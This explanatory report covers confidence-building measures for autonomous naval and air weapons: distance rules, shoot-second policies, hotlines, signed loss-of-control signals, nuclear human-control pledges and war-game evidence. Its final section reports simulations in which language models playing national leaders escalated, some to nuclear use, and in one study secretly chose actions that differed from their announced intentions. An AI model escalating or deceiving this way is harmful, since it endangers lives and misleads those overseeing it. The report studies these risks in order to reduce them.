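The 1972 agreement requires ships to remain "well clear" of each other. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans refused, and captains have judged the distance for themselves since. Software needs a specific distance, and if the two navies choose different ones, their vessels can start a fight even when both are following the rule.

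Suppose B programs its boats to stay 500 metres from other vessels, while A's boats treat anything that comes within a kilometre at high speed as a threat. B's boat obeys its own rule by turning away at 600 metres, but A's boat has already fired. If both are travelling towards each other at 40 knots, they cover the last 500 metres in about 12 seconds, which is too little time for an operator ashore to sort out the misunderstanding. An agreed distance of two kilometres would give operators about 49 seconds.

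The agreement would also have to cover what happens after an accidental breach. No distance rule would have stopped B's boat from swerving to avoid a fishing net. But the rules could require a boat that comes too close to slow down and send an agreed signal, and the other to turn away before doing anything else.

#### Shooting second

Under a "shoot-second" policy, autonomous craft fire only after someone has fired at them. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a country could announce on its own that its vessels will fire back if fired at. They compare this to announcing that you will drive on the right and recommending that others do the same. If every country followed the policy, no autonomous system would deliberately fire first.

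The policy of firing only when fired on helps because software is less likely to mistake something else for a shot than to mistake a harmless manoeuvre for an attack run. Suppose the boats of A and B meet 2,000 times a year. If their software wrongly detects an attack run once in 1,000 meetings, boats that may fire at attack runs will start two fights a year by mistake. If it wrongly detects a shot once in 100,000 meetings, boats that fire only when fired on will start an average of one fight every 50 years by mistake.

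The wording of the rule matters. In the strait, B's boats shot second, but at every vessel of the attacker's type. A better rule would let a boat fire back only at the vessel that had fired. The boat would have to know which vessel that was, and a third party might fire, for example from a hidden submarine, to set the two navies against each other.

The temptation to cheat depends on how likely war already seems. If six of B's boats each fire one missile at six of A's, and each missile has an 80% chance of hitting, A has about one boat left to reply with. When B's leaders don't expect war, this gains them very little, since they have destroyed some cheap boats and perhaps started a war. If they already expect war by morning, the salvo gives them a useful early advantage. A could reduce the temptation by keeping some boats out of range, so that no first salvo could destroy them all. But like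 the submarine rules, the shoot-second rule is riskiest to obey when war seems near, and I wouldn't expect it to survive for long after that. It would also be difficult to extend to crewed ships, because their captains will not wait for a missile to hit them before they fire.

#### Markings

An autonomous vessel could show that it is autonomous with paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast. But a light that means "autonomous" would not prove that a vessel is autonomous, because a navy can fit one to anything. Fighter pilots already use a more believable signal when they tilt a wing to show another pilot the missiles under it, since the missiles are really there.

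A navy would also have reasons to lie. It might mark a remotely controlled boat as autonomous so that others keep their distance, or leave the light off an autonomous one so that a rival assumes a person is watching. Honest markings would tell an enemy which vessels it can sink without killing anyone. "Level of autonomy" is also vague, especially for a boat that switches modes during a mission. Patriot's own operators lost track of which mode their batteries were in, and a foreign captain relying on a coloured light would be unlikely to do better. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand may be worse than no signal.

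A more useful marking would show which agreed signals the vessel can recognize. A foreign captain can test this by sending a signal and watching what the vessel does. In the strait, such a marking would have let A's boat detect that B's boat could not recognize its warning.

#### Closed areas

Governments could also keep autonomous systems out of certain places. The 2021 report suggests demilitarised zones, airliner routes, disputed waters, and other countries' exclusive economic zones. A violation is fairly easy to see if the boundary is clear, and the owner of a boat that slips across it in peacetime gains little.

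Reaching agreement is the difficult part, because holding back can look like giving up a claim. The EEZ suggestion would probably fail for this reason. If the United States agreed to keep its autonomous craft out of China's zone, it would give China part of what the harassment is meant to achieve. A smaller zone around a disputed reef has a better chance if the agreement includes a clause that staying away does not affect anyone's claim. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 contains such a clause, and seven governments have kept their claims there without fighting over them.

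### Rules about conduct, not code

The 2024 CNAS report, by the former submarine officer Thomas Shugart, sorts possible rules by whether a rival could check them:

| Easier to check | Harder to check |
|---|---|
| Where a visible craft is, and how fast it moves | How many craft are in the area altogether |
| How it behaves in ordinary encounters | When its instructions allow it to open fire |
| Its markings, lights and broadcasts | Whether software or a distant person controls it |
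| On some craft, which weapons it carries | Whether it carries nuclear weapons |

Shugart also thinks outsiders would struggle to verify who owns or operates a craft, and how a government would react to losing it.

The top row suggests that the limit of six boats a side in the strait may be hard to verify, because each navy can count the boats it sees but can't be sure it has seen them all.

Rules about software can backfire when two sides distrust each other. If B cannot check a promise A makes about its targeting program, B may wrongly suspect cheating and loosen its own rules in response. B can check a promise to stay two kilometres away, because its radar can measure the distance every day. Compliance then builds a record, and a breach gives B something specific to complain about at the next meeting. The 1972 agreement worked this way without either navy knowing the other's orders.

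Shoot-second falls between the two columns because a rival cannot read the instruction but will see the result if a boat fires first. If A's boats have met B's 300 times without firing first, B can be 95% confident that the chance of their doing so at any one meeting is below about 1%, as long as nobody has changed the software. It is best to treat shoot-second as a useful declaration and to rely on distances, speeds and signals for the rest.

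#### Three steps towards an agreement

Shugart recommends starting with something that does not need China's consent:

1. The United States declares its own rules for unmanned craft, together with allies and partners that already use the CUES signals, such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines. It reserves the right to suspend them.
2. American and Chinese officers use their existing maritime talks to agree on a minimal set of measures, which either side may suspend.
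3. The two governments negotiate a fuller agreement. It would provide radio frequencies for talking to unmanned craft and forbid blinding their navigation sensors or jamming their control links. It would also require safe flying near other aircraft and keep nuclear weapons off unmanned craft. Either side could exempt its unmanned systems at any time from everything except the nuclear rule.

The escape clauses make the agreement easier to sign, but they also look like a weakness because either side may well use them in a serious crisis. A government that openly suspends the agreement, rather than quietly disregarding it, at least warns its rival to expect different behaviour.

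According to Breaking Defense, Shugart expects the negotiations to be "a tough slog", with perhaps little help from China. Some Chinese experts think verification favours the stronger side, and Chinese officials tend to want trust before inspections, whereas Western officials hope inspections will create trust. Rules that each navy can check with its own radar avoid part of this dispute because nobody has to admit an inspector.

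Some interest has come from China and Russia. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would cover military AI, citing the 1972 agreement as an example. In August 2017 the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, named that agreement among those Russia and the United States could refresh, and the U.S. Naval Institute thought Washington might be missing the signal. Neither man's statement was a draft agreement. Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, argue for a wider US-China framework built on restraining behaviour.

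In 2023 UNIDIR researcher Ioana Puscas mapped the risks that confidence-building measures for military AI would have to address, including unreliable software, misplaced trust, miscalculation, escalation and the spread of the technology. Such a broad list suits talks among many governments, some of which have no armed drones, but two navies operating in the same strait can start with a much shorter one.

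### Keeping nuclear weapons under human control

Horowitz and Scharre proposed that people should make every decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and that states should not put nuclear weapons on unmanned bombers, submarines or other unmanned craft that are meant to return. Missiles have no crew either, but the people aboard a crewed submarine or bomber physically control whether it launches its weapons.

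A ban on automatic launch has a drawback for a state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation in that case. If such a state gives up automatic retaliation, it may feel more pressure to launch early on an uncertain warning. States without this fear give up almost nothing, because they intend to keep people in charge anyway. Cheating is also less of a worry for them, because a government that keeps human control for its own safety has no reason to abandon it if a rival secretly does.

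Britain, France and the United States committed themselves to human control over nuclear decisions in 2022. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first time the American and Chinese leaders had said this together. But the affirmation was only a sentence in the accounts of the meeting. It did not define control, provide a way to check it, or oblige either government to show that it was complying. Biden left office nine weeks later, so the affirmation's value now depends on whether Donald Trump and Xi choose to honour it.

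As far as Horowitz and Scharre knew in 2021, no nuclear power had put nuclear weapons on an unmanned craft designed to return, and it is easier to ban something that nobody yet has. Russia may be the obstacle, because it has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and Vladimir Putin announced a test in October 2025. A ban on arming only returning craft would probably not cover Poseidon, which would carry its warhead to the target as a torpedo does. Under Shugart's wording, no unmanned vessel could carry nuclear weapons, but he proposed it for the United States and China, not Russia.

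The wider ban would be hard to verify from outside. It also partly conflicts with the Pentagon's practice of not discussing whether a particular ship or aircraft carries nuclear weapons, although a statement about unmanned craft in general would reveal little.

### Traffic rules for ships and aircraft without crews

In 2011 the head of the US Navy, Admiral Gary Roughead, rejected a special agreement with China because he thought the ordinary rules of the road were enough. For crewed ships this was reasonable. The collision regulations that nearly all seagoing vessels follow also apply to warships, and they clearly set out which ship turns and which holds course.

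The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea assume that somebody is on board. They require every vessel to keep a lookout "by sight and hearing", and lawyers disagree about whether cameras and microphones count. The law of the sea defines a warship as having a crew under military discipline, so it is unclear whether an unmanned boat has a warship's immunity from seizure. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone in the South China Sea and kept it for five days.

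The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has been slow to fill these gaps. In early 2024 it planned to have a voluntary code for autonomous ships in effect in 2025 and a mandatory one in 2028. By mid-2025 it had postponed adoption of the voluntary code to May 2026 and the start of the mandatory one to January 2032. The code is for cargo ships, and though it may influence how designers program military vessels, it will not set rules for encounters between armed boats.

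The gap is larger in the air. Redden and Saunders found no universal written rules for encounters between military aircraft over international waters, only habits that pilots had developed over decades. Because those habits aren't written down, a software designer can't copy them from a rulebook. The International Civil Aviation Organization scheduled its first full operating standards for remotely piloted aircraft to apply from November 2026, but they cover only civil aircraft with a pilot on the ground, which excludes military drones and drones that fly themselves. The 2015 US-China rules for aircraft would be a better starting point than anything in civil aviation, if both governments agreed that they apply to drones.

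### Rules against deliberate provocation

The most serious objection to these proposals is that rules of conduct do not restrain someone who wants an incident. The Russian pilot who hit the American MQ-9 drone in March 2023 knew what safe flying required, and Shugart concedes that confidence-building measures probably would not have prevented the collision. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records that American and Russian officers held their annual review under the 1972 agreement nine months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Those regular meetings did not prevent the collision either.

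Some provocations, however, are not ordered by the government. In April 2014 a Russian attack aircraft flew low near the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Black Sea. The Russian fleet commander later presented the flight as a show of resolve, but Putin, quoted by Russia Matters, said the commanders had not told him and called it "hooliganism". If Putin was telling the truth, a complaint to Moscow would have reached someone with a reason to stop such flights, and even if he was not, the rules gave him a way to disown the flight without backing down in public. Two Russian aircraft made low passes over the same ship in the Baltic in April 2016, so any orders Moscow gave its commanders to stop had no lasting effect.

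Rules also make a provocation easier to recognise. If most drones keep two kilometres away and answer signals, one that comes within 50 metres has either malfunctioned or been sent that close on purpose, and the other side can ask its operators which. Without a shared rule, the drone might just be following different instructions.

For autonomous weapons, though, how the struck craft responds matters more than the provocation. The MQ-9 had no instruction to defend itself, so the collision ended with a lost drone. An armed drone programmed to fire back when attacked would need a way to determine whether ramming counts as an attack. If it does, a reckless pilot can start a battle by clipping a propeller. A shoot-second agreement should therefore permit return fire only in response to weapons fire. The drawback is that a rival can ram unmanned craft without fear of being shot at, and may do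 it often. Governments would need other responses, such as sending an escort, demanding compensation or publishing the evidence, as the Pentagon did when it released the MQ-9's video of the Russian jets two days after the collision.

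## Communicating during an incident: hotlines, notices and loss-of-control signals

The Pentagon could take two days to publish its video of the MQ-9 collision because nobody was going to start shooting in the meantime. In the strait, A's first missile drew return fire within seconds, and the fighting reached the northern boats a minute later. To stop this escalation by talking, A would have to get a message to someone who could halt B's boats, and that person would have to believe it.

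### What the message should contain

On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty* and killed 34 of its crew. President Lyndon Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the ship, which Moscow might easily have mistaken for an attack on Egypt. So Johnson wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and asked him to tell the others concerned. Kosygin passed the message to Egypt.

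Johnson was explaining something he had ordered. A government whose own weapon has misfired has more to explain. At minute 5, A's message to B might contain these points:

- **System:** A's boat 4, at a stated position, fired one missile at 2:11 a.m.
- **Orders:** No person chose the target.
- **Control:** All of A's surviving boats have halted except 7 and 9, which are not responding.
- **Action:** A is still trying to reach those two, and their software will disarm them at 2:40.
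- **What B may do:** B can sink boats 7 and 9, and A will not treat that as an attack.

It can be hard to say whether an attack was ordered. CNAS warned in 2021 that a rival may not know whether any human intended what an autonomous system did. In the strait, even A's own officers could disagree about that. Boat 4 was following a rule they had approved, so it would be false to say it malfunctioned, but nobody wanted the sinking. A could accurately say that no person chose the target, though B may find this evasive.

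The last point would be the most useful to B's operator, but it is also the one A would least like to send, because it gives up two boats and reveals that jamming works on them.

### How quickly each level can respond

| Who acts | When, in the strait | Channel | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boats' software | Within seconds | Standard radio signals | For navigation and lost links, but a signal for mistaken fire is only an idea |
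| Operators | Minutes 3 to 5 | A line between control rooms | None publicly known for armed unmanned boats, though Russia and the United States had one for aircraft over Syria |
| Fleet headquarters | Minute 15 | Military telephone links | Yes, including one between the United States and China |
| Heads of government | Minute 40 | Leaders' hotlines | Yes, between several pairs of rivals |

Suppose the two control rooms have a hotline, and A's operator calls at minute 5, after sending the halt command. If B's operator needs two minutes to understand the message and halt B's boats, the boats stop at minute 7. By then, one of their missiles has killed eleven sailors.

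If the first shot opens the line automatically, the operators can start talking at minute 1. Even if they need three minutes to agree on a halt, B's boats stop at minute 4 and the sailors probably live. But this works only if B's operator has the authority to halt the boats in response to a call from the other side. An operator who must first ask headquarters gets an answer at about minute 15.

### Radio signals between the craft

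Ships already have a signal for loss of control. Under the collision regulations, a vessel that cannot manoeuvre as the rules require shows two red lights, one above the other, or two black balls by day. It can also broadcast the status "not under command" over the tracking system that most large ships carry. American air traffic controllers recognise transponder code 7400 as the signal that a drone has lost its control link. These signals warn others to keep clear but don't show whether the craft may still shoot.

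For an armed boat, designers of the loss-of-control signal that CNAS recommended in 2024 would have to solve several more problems.

A boat that misclassifies a situation usually cannot detect the error. Boat 4 classified a swerve as an attack run, so its software detected no fault to announce. The signal should therefore depend on events that the boat can register without interpreting them, such as firing a weapon, not receiving its operator's regular signal or leaving its patrol area. If a boat broadcast "I have fired and am now holding fire" after every shot, B's software would at least have information to act on.

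An enemy could also forge the signal, but a digital signature would prevent most forgeries. A keeps a secret key on each boat and gives B a matching public key. B's boats can use the public key to check that a message came from A, but not to create one. The message should include the time and position, so that nobody can record a genuine one and replay it later.

A signature doesn't prove the sender is honest. If B's boats held fire after every signed claim of a mistake, A could fire one missile from each of its six southern boats and claim six accidents. B could instead program its boats to accept one such claim per patrol and to fire back at any vessel that shot again. At worst, A would then get one shot at an unmanned boat without return fire.

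A government could make its loss-of-control signal more believable by declaring that anyone may disable, tow away or sink any of its craft that broadcasts it. A navy that used the signal as cover for sending a boat into a rival's harbour would then expect to lose the boat. But a rival could also jam a boat until it broadcast the signal, then tow it away. Navies might accept that risk for a cheap patrol boat, but probably not for one carrying secret equipment.

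Loss-of-control signals are the only means of communication fast enough to affect an exchange that lasts only seconds, and no known agreement between rivals requires their weapons to recognize these signals.

### Lines between control rooms

In October 2015, three weeks after Russian aircraft began bombing in Syria, Russia and the United States agreed on flight safety rules and a telephone line between their officers in the region. Officers used the line daily to keep their aircraft apart.

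They also used it during a mistaken attack. On 17 September 2016, aircraft of the American-led coalition bombed Syrian government troops near Deir ez-Zor, believing them to be Islamic State fighters. American officers had warned the Russians of the strike but had given the wrong location. When the Russians realised what was happening and called, their usual contact was not at the desk, and the caller chose to wait for that officer instead of giving the message to someone else. American investigators later found that this delayed the message by 27 minutes, during which the coalition made 15 of its 37 strikes. Once the message got through, the attack stopped within minutes.

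The hotline worked in that one side told the other to stop a mistaken attack and it did. It could have prevented 15 more strikes if the caller had told whoever picked up, "you are bombing the wrong people". A hotline for unmanned forces would need an agreed phrase that obliges the person who answers to halt the attack before asking questions, and both sides would have to practise using it. The delay would be much worse with autonomous weapons, because 27 minutes is long enough for the 20 faulty drones in the earlier examples to empty their magazines twice.

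In February 2018, several hundred fighters allied with the Syrian government, many of them Russian mercenaries, attacked a post where American troops were stationed. Russian officers said over the same line that the attackers were not theirs. American aircraft and artillery then destroyed much of the force, and Moscow did not retaliate. By disowning the fighters, Russia gave them up and kept the fight from becoming one between the two states. A's message would do the same with boats 7 and 9.

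### Leaders' hotlines

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the American government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Moscow and Washington, which opened that August. It carried text, not voice, over a pair of teleprinter circuits. Each side wrote in its own language. Written messages gave leaders time to think and translators an exact text to work from. Operators at both ends have tested the line every hour.

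Leaders first used the line in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when Kosygin wrote to Johnson about the fighting in the Middle East. Johnson replied within about an hour. They exchanged about 20 messages in six days, including Johnson's message about the *Liberty*, which he sent more than three hours after the attack on the ship began. On the last day, Kosygin used the line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved the American fleet closer to the coast. Leaders used the line again during the wars between India and Pakistan in 1971 and between Israel and its neighbours in 1973.

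Nobody can show that war would have followed without the hotline. The *Liberty* message is the best evidence that the hotline helped, because it explained a specific movement that Moscow could otherwise have misread. But a reply that takes an hour would arrive far too late for the first battle in the strait.

At minute 40 the admirals are asking for permission to attack, so leaders can still affect what happens next. Leaders may also need to explain why drones that have lost contact are still attacking after a ceasefire. If A has four such drones in the air, it can tell B where they are likely to be, when their fuel will run out, and that B is free to shoot them down. Without that message, B would probably conclude that A had agreed to the ceasefire in bad faith.

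### Notices before a deployment

A could tell B in advance much of what it would otherwise need to explain in a crisis. For the strait, a deployment notice of the kind CNAS proposed might give the number of boats, the dates and area of the patrol, the signals the boats recognise and a telephone number for their control room.

Notices of this kind are routine for missile tests and large exercises. The 1972 naval agreement required them for dangerous activities at sea, and in 2014 the United States and China agreed to notify each other of some major military activities. No known agreement requires notice of an autonomous patrol.

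A government that receives a notice also has to pass it to the people watching for attacks. In December 1994 Norway informed Russia and other countries that scientists would launch a large research rocket to study the northern lights. The notice gave a period of several weeks because the launch depended on the weather and the aurora. It never reached the Russian radar crews. When the rocket rose from northern Norway on 25 January 1995, its speed and path looked to them like those of a missile from an American submarine. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, the Russians could see that the rocket was heading away from their territory, and it fell into the sea near Spitsbergen.

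Researchers disagree about how close the 1995 incident came to disaster. Relations were good at the time, and a single rocket would have been an unlikely way to start a war. But the incident shows that one government office can raise an alarm while another has the right information. The remedy is a second notice on the day, sent directly to the radar operators, who must confirm receipt. For unmanned patrols, B would also have to load the notice into its boats' software, or the boats would still classify A's patrol as unexpected.

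Navies have reasons to refuse to give notice, since a rival would learn where to look for the boats, and a surveillance patrol loses much of its value if everyone expects it. In a disputed strait, A may worry that giving notice looks like asking for permission, while B may worry that accepting it looks like giving permission. A clause like the one on existing claims in the Antarctic Treaty would be useful here too.

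### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

China has often been unreachable during crises with the United States. After a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided in April 2001, American officials spent hours telephoning Chinese counterparts who did not pick up. The two defence ministries have had a secure telephone link since 2008. But when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary. The ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

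Officials may have stayed silent in 2001 because they did not dare speak before their leaders had decided what to say, and better procedures could shorten that delay. The 2023 case is more worrying for anyone designing a hotline, because refusing to talk was the policy. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended the hotline in August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and agreed in November 2023 to reopen it. The two sides have made little use of it since.

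Contacts between the US and Chinese militaries have improved a good deal this year. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Their working group met on 2 and 3 November, and Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that it discussed additional channels. Two weeks later, naval officers from both sides met in Shanghai under the 1998 maritime accord. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* adds that these talks have taken place twice a year since resuming in April 2024.

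The memorandum remained unsigned at the start of December. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress to differing views within the American government. World Journal's *防台海擦槍走火？*, relaying the South China Morning Post, reports that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree about what it should cover. It also quotes a Chinese analyst who thinks the existing arrangements can deal with close encounters between ships and aircraft but not with a crisis over Taiwan or one involving nuclear weapons. Most of these arrangements, however, are meetings, which can review a close encounter months later but give the two sides no way to talk while it is happening.

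A separate channel for AI incidents comes closer to what the strait would need. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that negotiators proposed in September that the United States and China tell each other when an autonomous system had done something that could look like an attack. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed that month to set up a channel. In a November speech, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries were still creating it and that it was meant to give notice of serious incidents involving each country's advanced AI models (Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта*, 2026).

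That description fits a runaway hacking agent better than a patrol boat with a small classifier. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks how the text will define an incident and who will staff each end of the channel. If two technology officials staff it, they will have to reach a naval officer before they can halt anything. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations for the new channel, finds that the existing lines lack adequate speed, expertise, procedures and resilience.

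After the leaders' November meeting, Bessent also said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A could argue that its boats met that standard because officers had approved the boats' firing rules and an operator was watching.

### Why the other side might believe it

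In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov's screen falsely showed five American missiles. A denial from Washington would have been true but almost useless as evidence, because a government that had launched a surprise attack would also have denied it to gain time. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and the two governments were publicly accusing each other of lying. The United States also had no attack to halt as a sign of good faith. The best evidence had to come from Soviet ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later and found none.

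Leaders have used hotlines to deceive each other. In December 1979, President Jimmy Carter used the hotline to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, although they had just killed the head of that government.

A's claim of an accident should change B's mind only slightly if A would be almost as likely to make it after a deliberate attack. Suppose B thinks an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. If A would certainly say so if it were an accident, and would still claim one nine times in ten after a deliberate attack, the claim should raise B's estimate that this was an accident from 50% to only about 53%.

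A could also halt its boats where B's radar can see them. Halted boats are easy targets, so A might do this after nine in ten accidents but only one in ten deliberate attacks. Together, the claim and the halt would raise B's estimate of the chance of an accident to about 91%. If B had expected an attack and initially put that chance at only 10%, the same evidence would raise it to about 53%, which may not be enough to make an admiral hold fire. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a channel works best between governments that were not already expecting war.

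A can add to the evidence by sending B the live positions of its boats. B can compare them with its own radar, and a match makes A's account of which boats have halted more believable. The data would help B aim if the fighting resumed, which is partly why a deliberate attacker would hesitate to send it. A's internal logs are weaker evidence because A could have edited them before sharing them.

Accepting losses is even stronger evidence. If B's return fire has sunk three of A's boats and A does not retaliate, A is behaving as if it really wants the incident to end. Accepting losses is easier when nobody was aboard, as with the MQ-9.

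Compensation and punishment come later and have a mixed record. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The United States said its planners had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. President Bill Clinton apologised, but Jiang Zemin did not take his call for a week. The United States later paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the building, and the CIA dismissed an officer, but China never accepted the American explanation.

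In March 2022, India's air force accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that flew more than 120 kilometres into Pakistan. India took two days to admit it, although the two armies have a hotline, and refused Pakistan's request for a joint investigation. It dismissed three officers that August. Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. The missile had killed nobody, and a single unarmed missile made little sense as an attack, much like the five missiles in Petrov's false alarm.

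A government could promise beforehand to pay for any vessel its unmanned boats hit by mistake, and to let the other side's officers question the operators. That promise would have no effect at minute 2, but at minute 40 it would give B's leaders a reason to wait for an investigation before letting their admirals fire.

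## Testing the brakes in war games and simulations

A promise of compensation helps at minute 40 only if B's leaders decide to wait. Nobody can stage a real crisis to find out whether they would, so researchers use war games in which people or AI models play rival leaders and commanders in an invented crisis.

Researchers can use war games to test whether forces with autonomous weapons escalate more than forces without them, by running the same crisis with and without the weapons. They can also test whether a particular brake, such as a circuit breaker or a hotline, reduces escalation, by keeping the weapons the same and adding or removing the brake. Few published games make either comparison.

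### Games with human players

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a war game with AI and autonomous systems for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, and players switched their weapons to different autonomy settings to show resolve. If governments did the same, they would loosen the brakes on their weapons just as a crisis became dangerous. Rivals might also miss the signal, because they can't easily tell whether software or a person controls a drone. RAND calls the report exploratory, and a single game can't show what the same players would have done with slower, crewed forces.

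In the same year, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues adapted a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles (*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, 2020). Their game represented the weapons more directly, but they used it to examine how well the vehicles fought, not whether a crisis spread.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger and better controlled experiment from Stanford. Its 214 participants had backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence and universities, and worked in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a simulated standoff near Taiwan, in which small Chinese militia boats crowded an American carrier group. The group had a new AI defence system that could fire by itself.

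In the first half, the teams recommended rules of engagement, ranging from holding fire at all costs to letting the AI choose targets and shoot. The researchers told some teams that the system had assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time in tests, and others 95–99%. They also varied how well the crew was trained. In the second half, the president has turned on the system regardless of the team's advice, and it has fired on the militia boats and caused many casualties. Some teams then learned that China was moving to take control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan. Others learned that China had condemned the attack, called for calm and pulled its boats back.

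China's behaviour changed what the teams chose, but the system's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that leaders will restrict unreliable weapons more tightly. However, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. If the teams were evenly divided, 24 heard the low accuracy figure and 24 the high one. With groups of that size, the experiment would have had less than an even chance of detecting a fall in the share of teams choosing automatic fire from 50% with the high figure to 25% with the low one.

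The Stanford game tested whether safer equipment changes leaders' decisions. It could not show whether a brake would have prevented the misfire, because every team faced the same misfire. Every version included the AI weapon, so the game also could not show whether automation makes escalation more likely.

CNAS compared confidence-building measures directly in an exercise it ran with the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. According to Founders Pledge, the exercise took place at a workshop for officials, officers, AI experts and academics. It was set in 2030, with China holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands and the United States sending forces to support the Philippines. Both sides had large numbers of autonomous craft. Jacquelyn Schneider, who co-wrote the Stanford study, divided the participants into groups and asked how the crisis might go with different measures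 already in place.

Participants in an exercise convened by Thomas Shugart concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for unmanned craft even if China refused or cheated, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. Shugart thinks the United States would give up little by doing so, because it would probably program its craft that way anyway. But he reports that the rules may not work in a full-blown crisis.

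I would treat both conclusions as expert opinion. The accounts by Founders Pledge and Shugart don't give the number of groups or how each group's crisis ended, so readers can't calculate how much any measure helped. The participants had also spent part of the workshop discussing a draft paper that proposed the measures, so their behavior is a poor guide to how leaders who had never thought about the measures would act.

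### Losing a drone as a half-step

In War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, Shugart explains why governments might drop the rules when they seem most needed. In a severe crisis, each side may want to show resolve without killing anyone. Shooting down a drone is more forceful than a protest but less likely to start a war than sinking a crewed ship. Shugart calls unmanned craft a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, the series of steps from a protest to all-out war. A rule against ramming or jamming unmanned craft removes this option, so a government might suspend the rule and believe it was being careful.

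Some evidence for the half-step comes from outside the CNAS exercise. In June 2019, after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In war games run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, groups that lost a drone responded less aggressively than groups that lost a crewed aircraft.

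However, Shugart expects unmanned craft to make clashes more frequent as well as milder, and the added clashes could outweigh the lower risk from each one. If the chance that a clash leads to war fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500 when no crew was aboard, but clashes became ten times as common, the expected number of wars would double.

RAND's players also found that crewed forces may deter better than unmanned ones. This may be because a rival has less to fear from attacking a drone if the government that owns it can easily accept the loss, which is also what makes the half-step attractive.

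The half-step also doesn't help against automatic return fire, like that of B's boats, or when an unmanned craft kills people, as in the Stanford game, where the victims were fishermen.

### Language models as national leaders

Since 2024, researchers have also run simulated crises in which large language models make the decisions. These studies automate the leaders instead of the weapons, so they address a related question about automation.

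*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, set the pattern for later simulations. In each run, one language model played eight invented countries that interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from a list of 27 actions, and another language model described the consequences. The researchers scored each action, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and ran each simulation ten times.

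All five models escalated, even from a peaceful start. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions, sometimes with little warning. It also cites similar results from 2025 for 12 newer models. Few armed forces would use the worst of the original five, a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback.

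Lamparth and colleagues gave their Taiwan scenario to three OpenAI models as well as to people, with 80 simulated games for each set-up. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The newer models behaved less like the experts but were not always more aggressive, since GPT-3.5 was the most likely to fire on Chinese vessels. The models also played a team of "strict pacifists" the same way as a team of "aggressive sociopaths", so they are poor stand-ins for particular leaders.

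Companies have since replaced all of these models. More recently, in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other and against copies of themselves in 21 nuclear crises lasting 329 turns in total. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action that didn't have to match it. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The options included eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model ever chose any of them.

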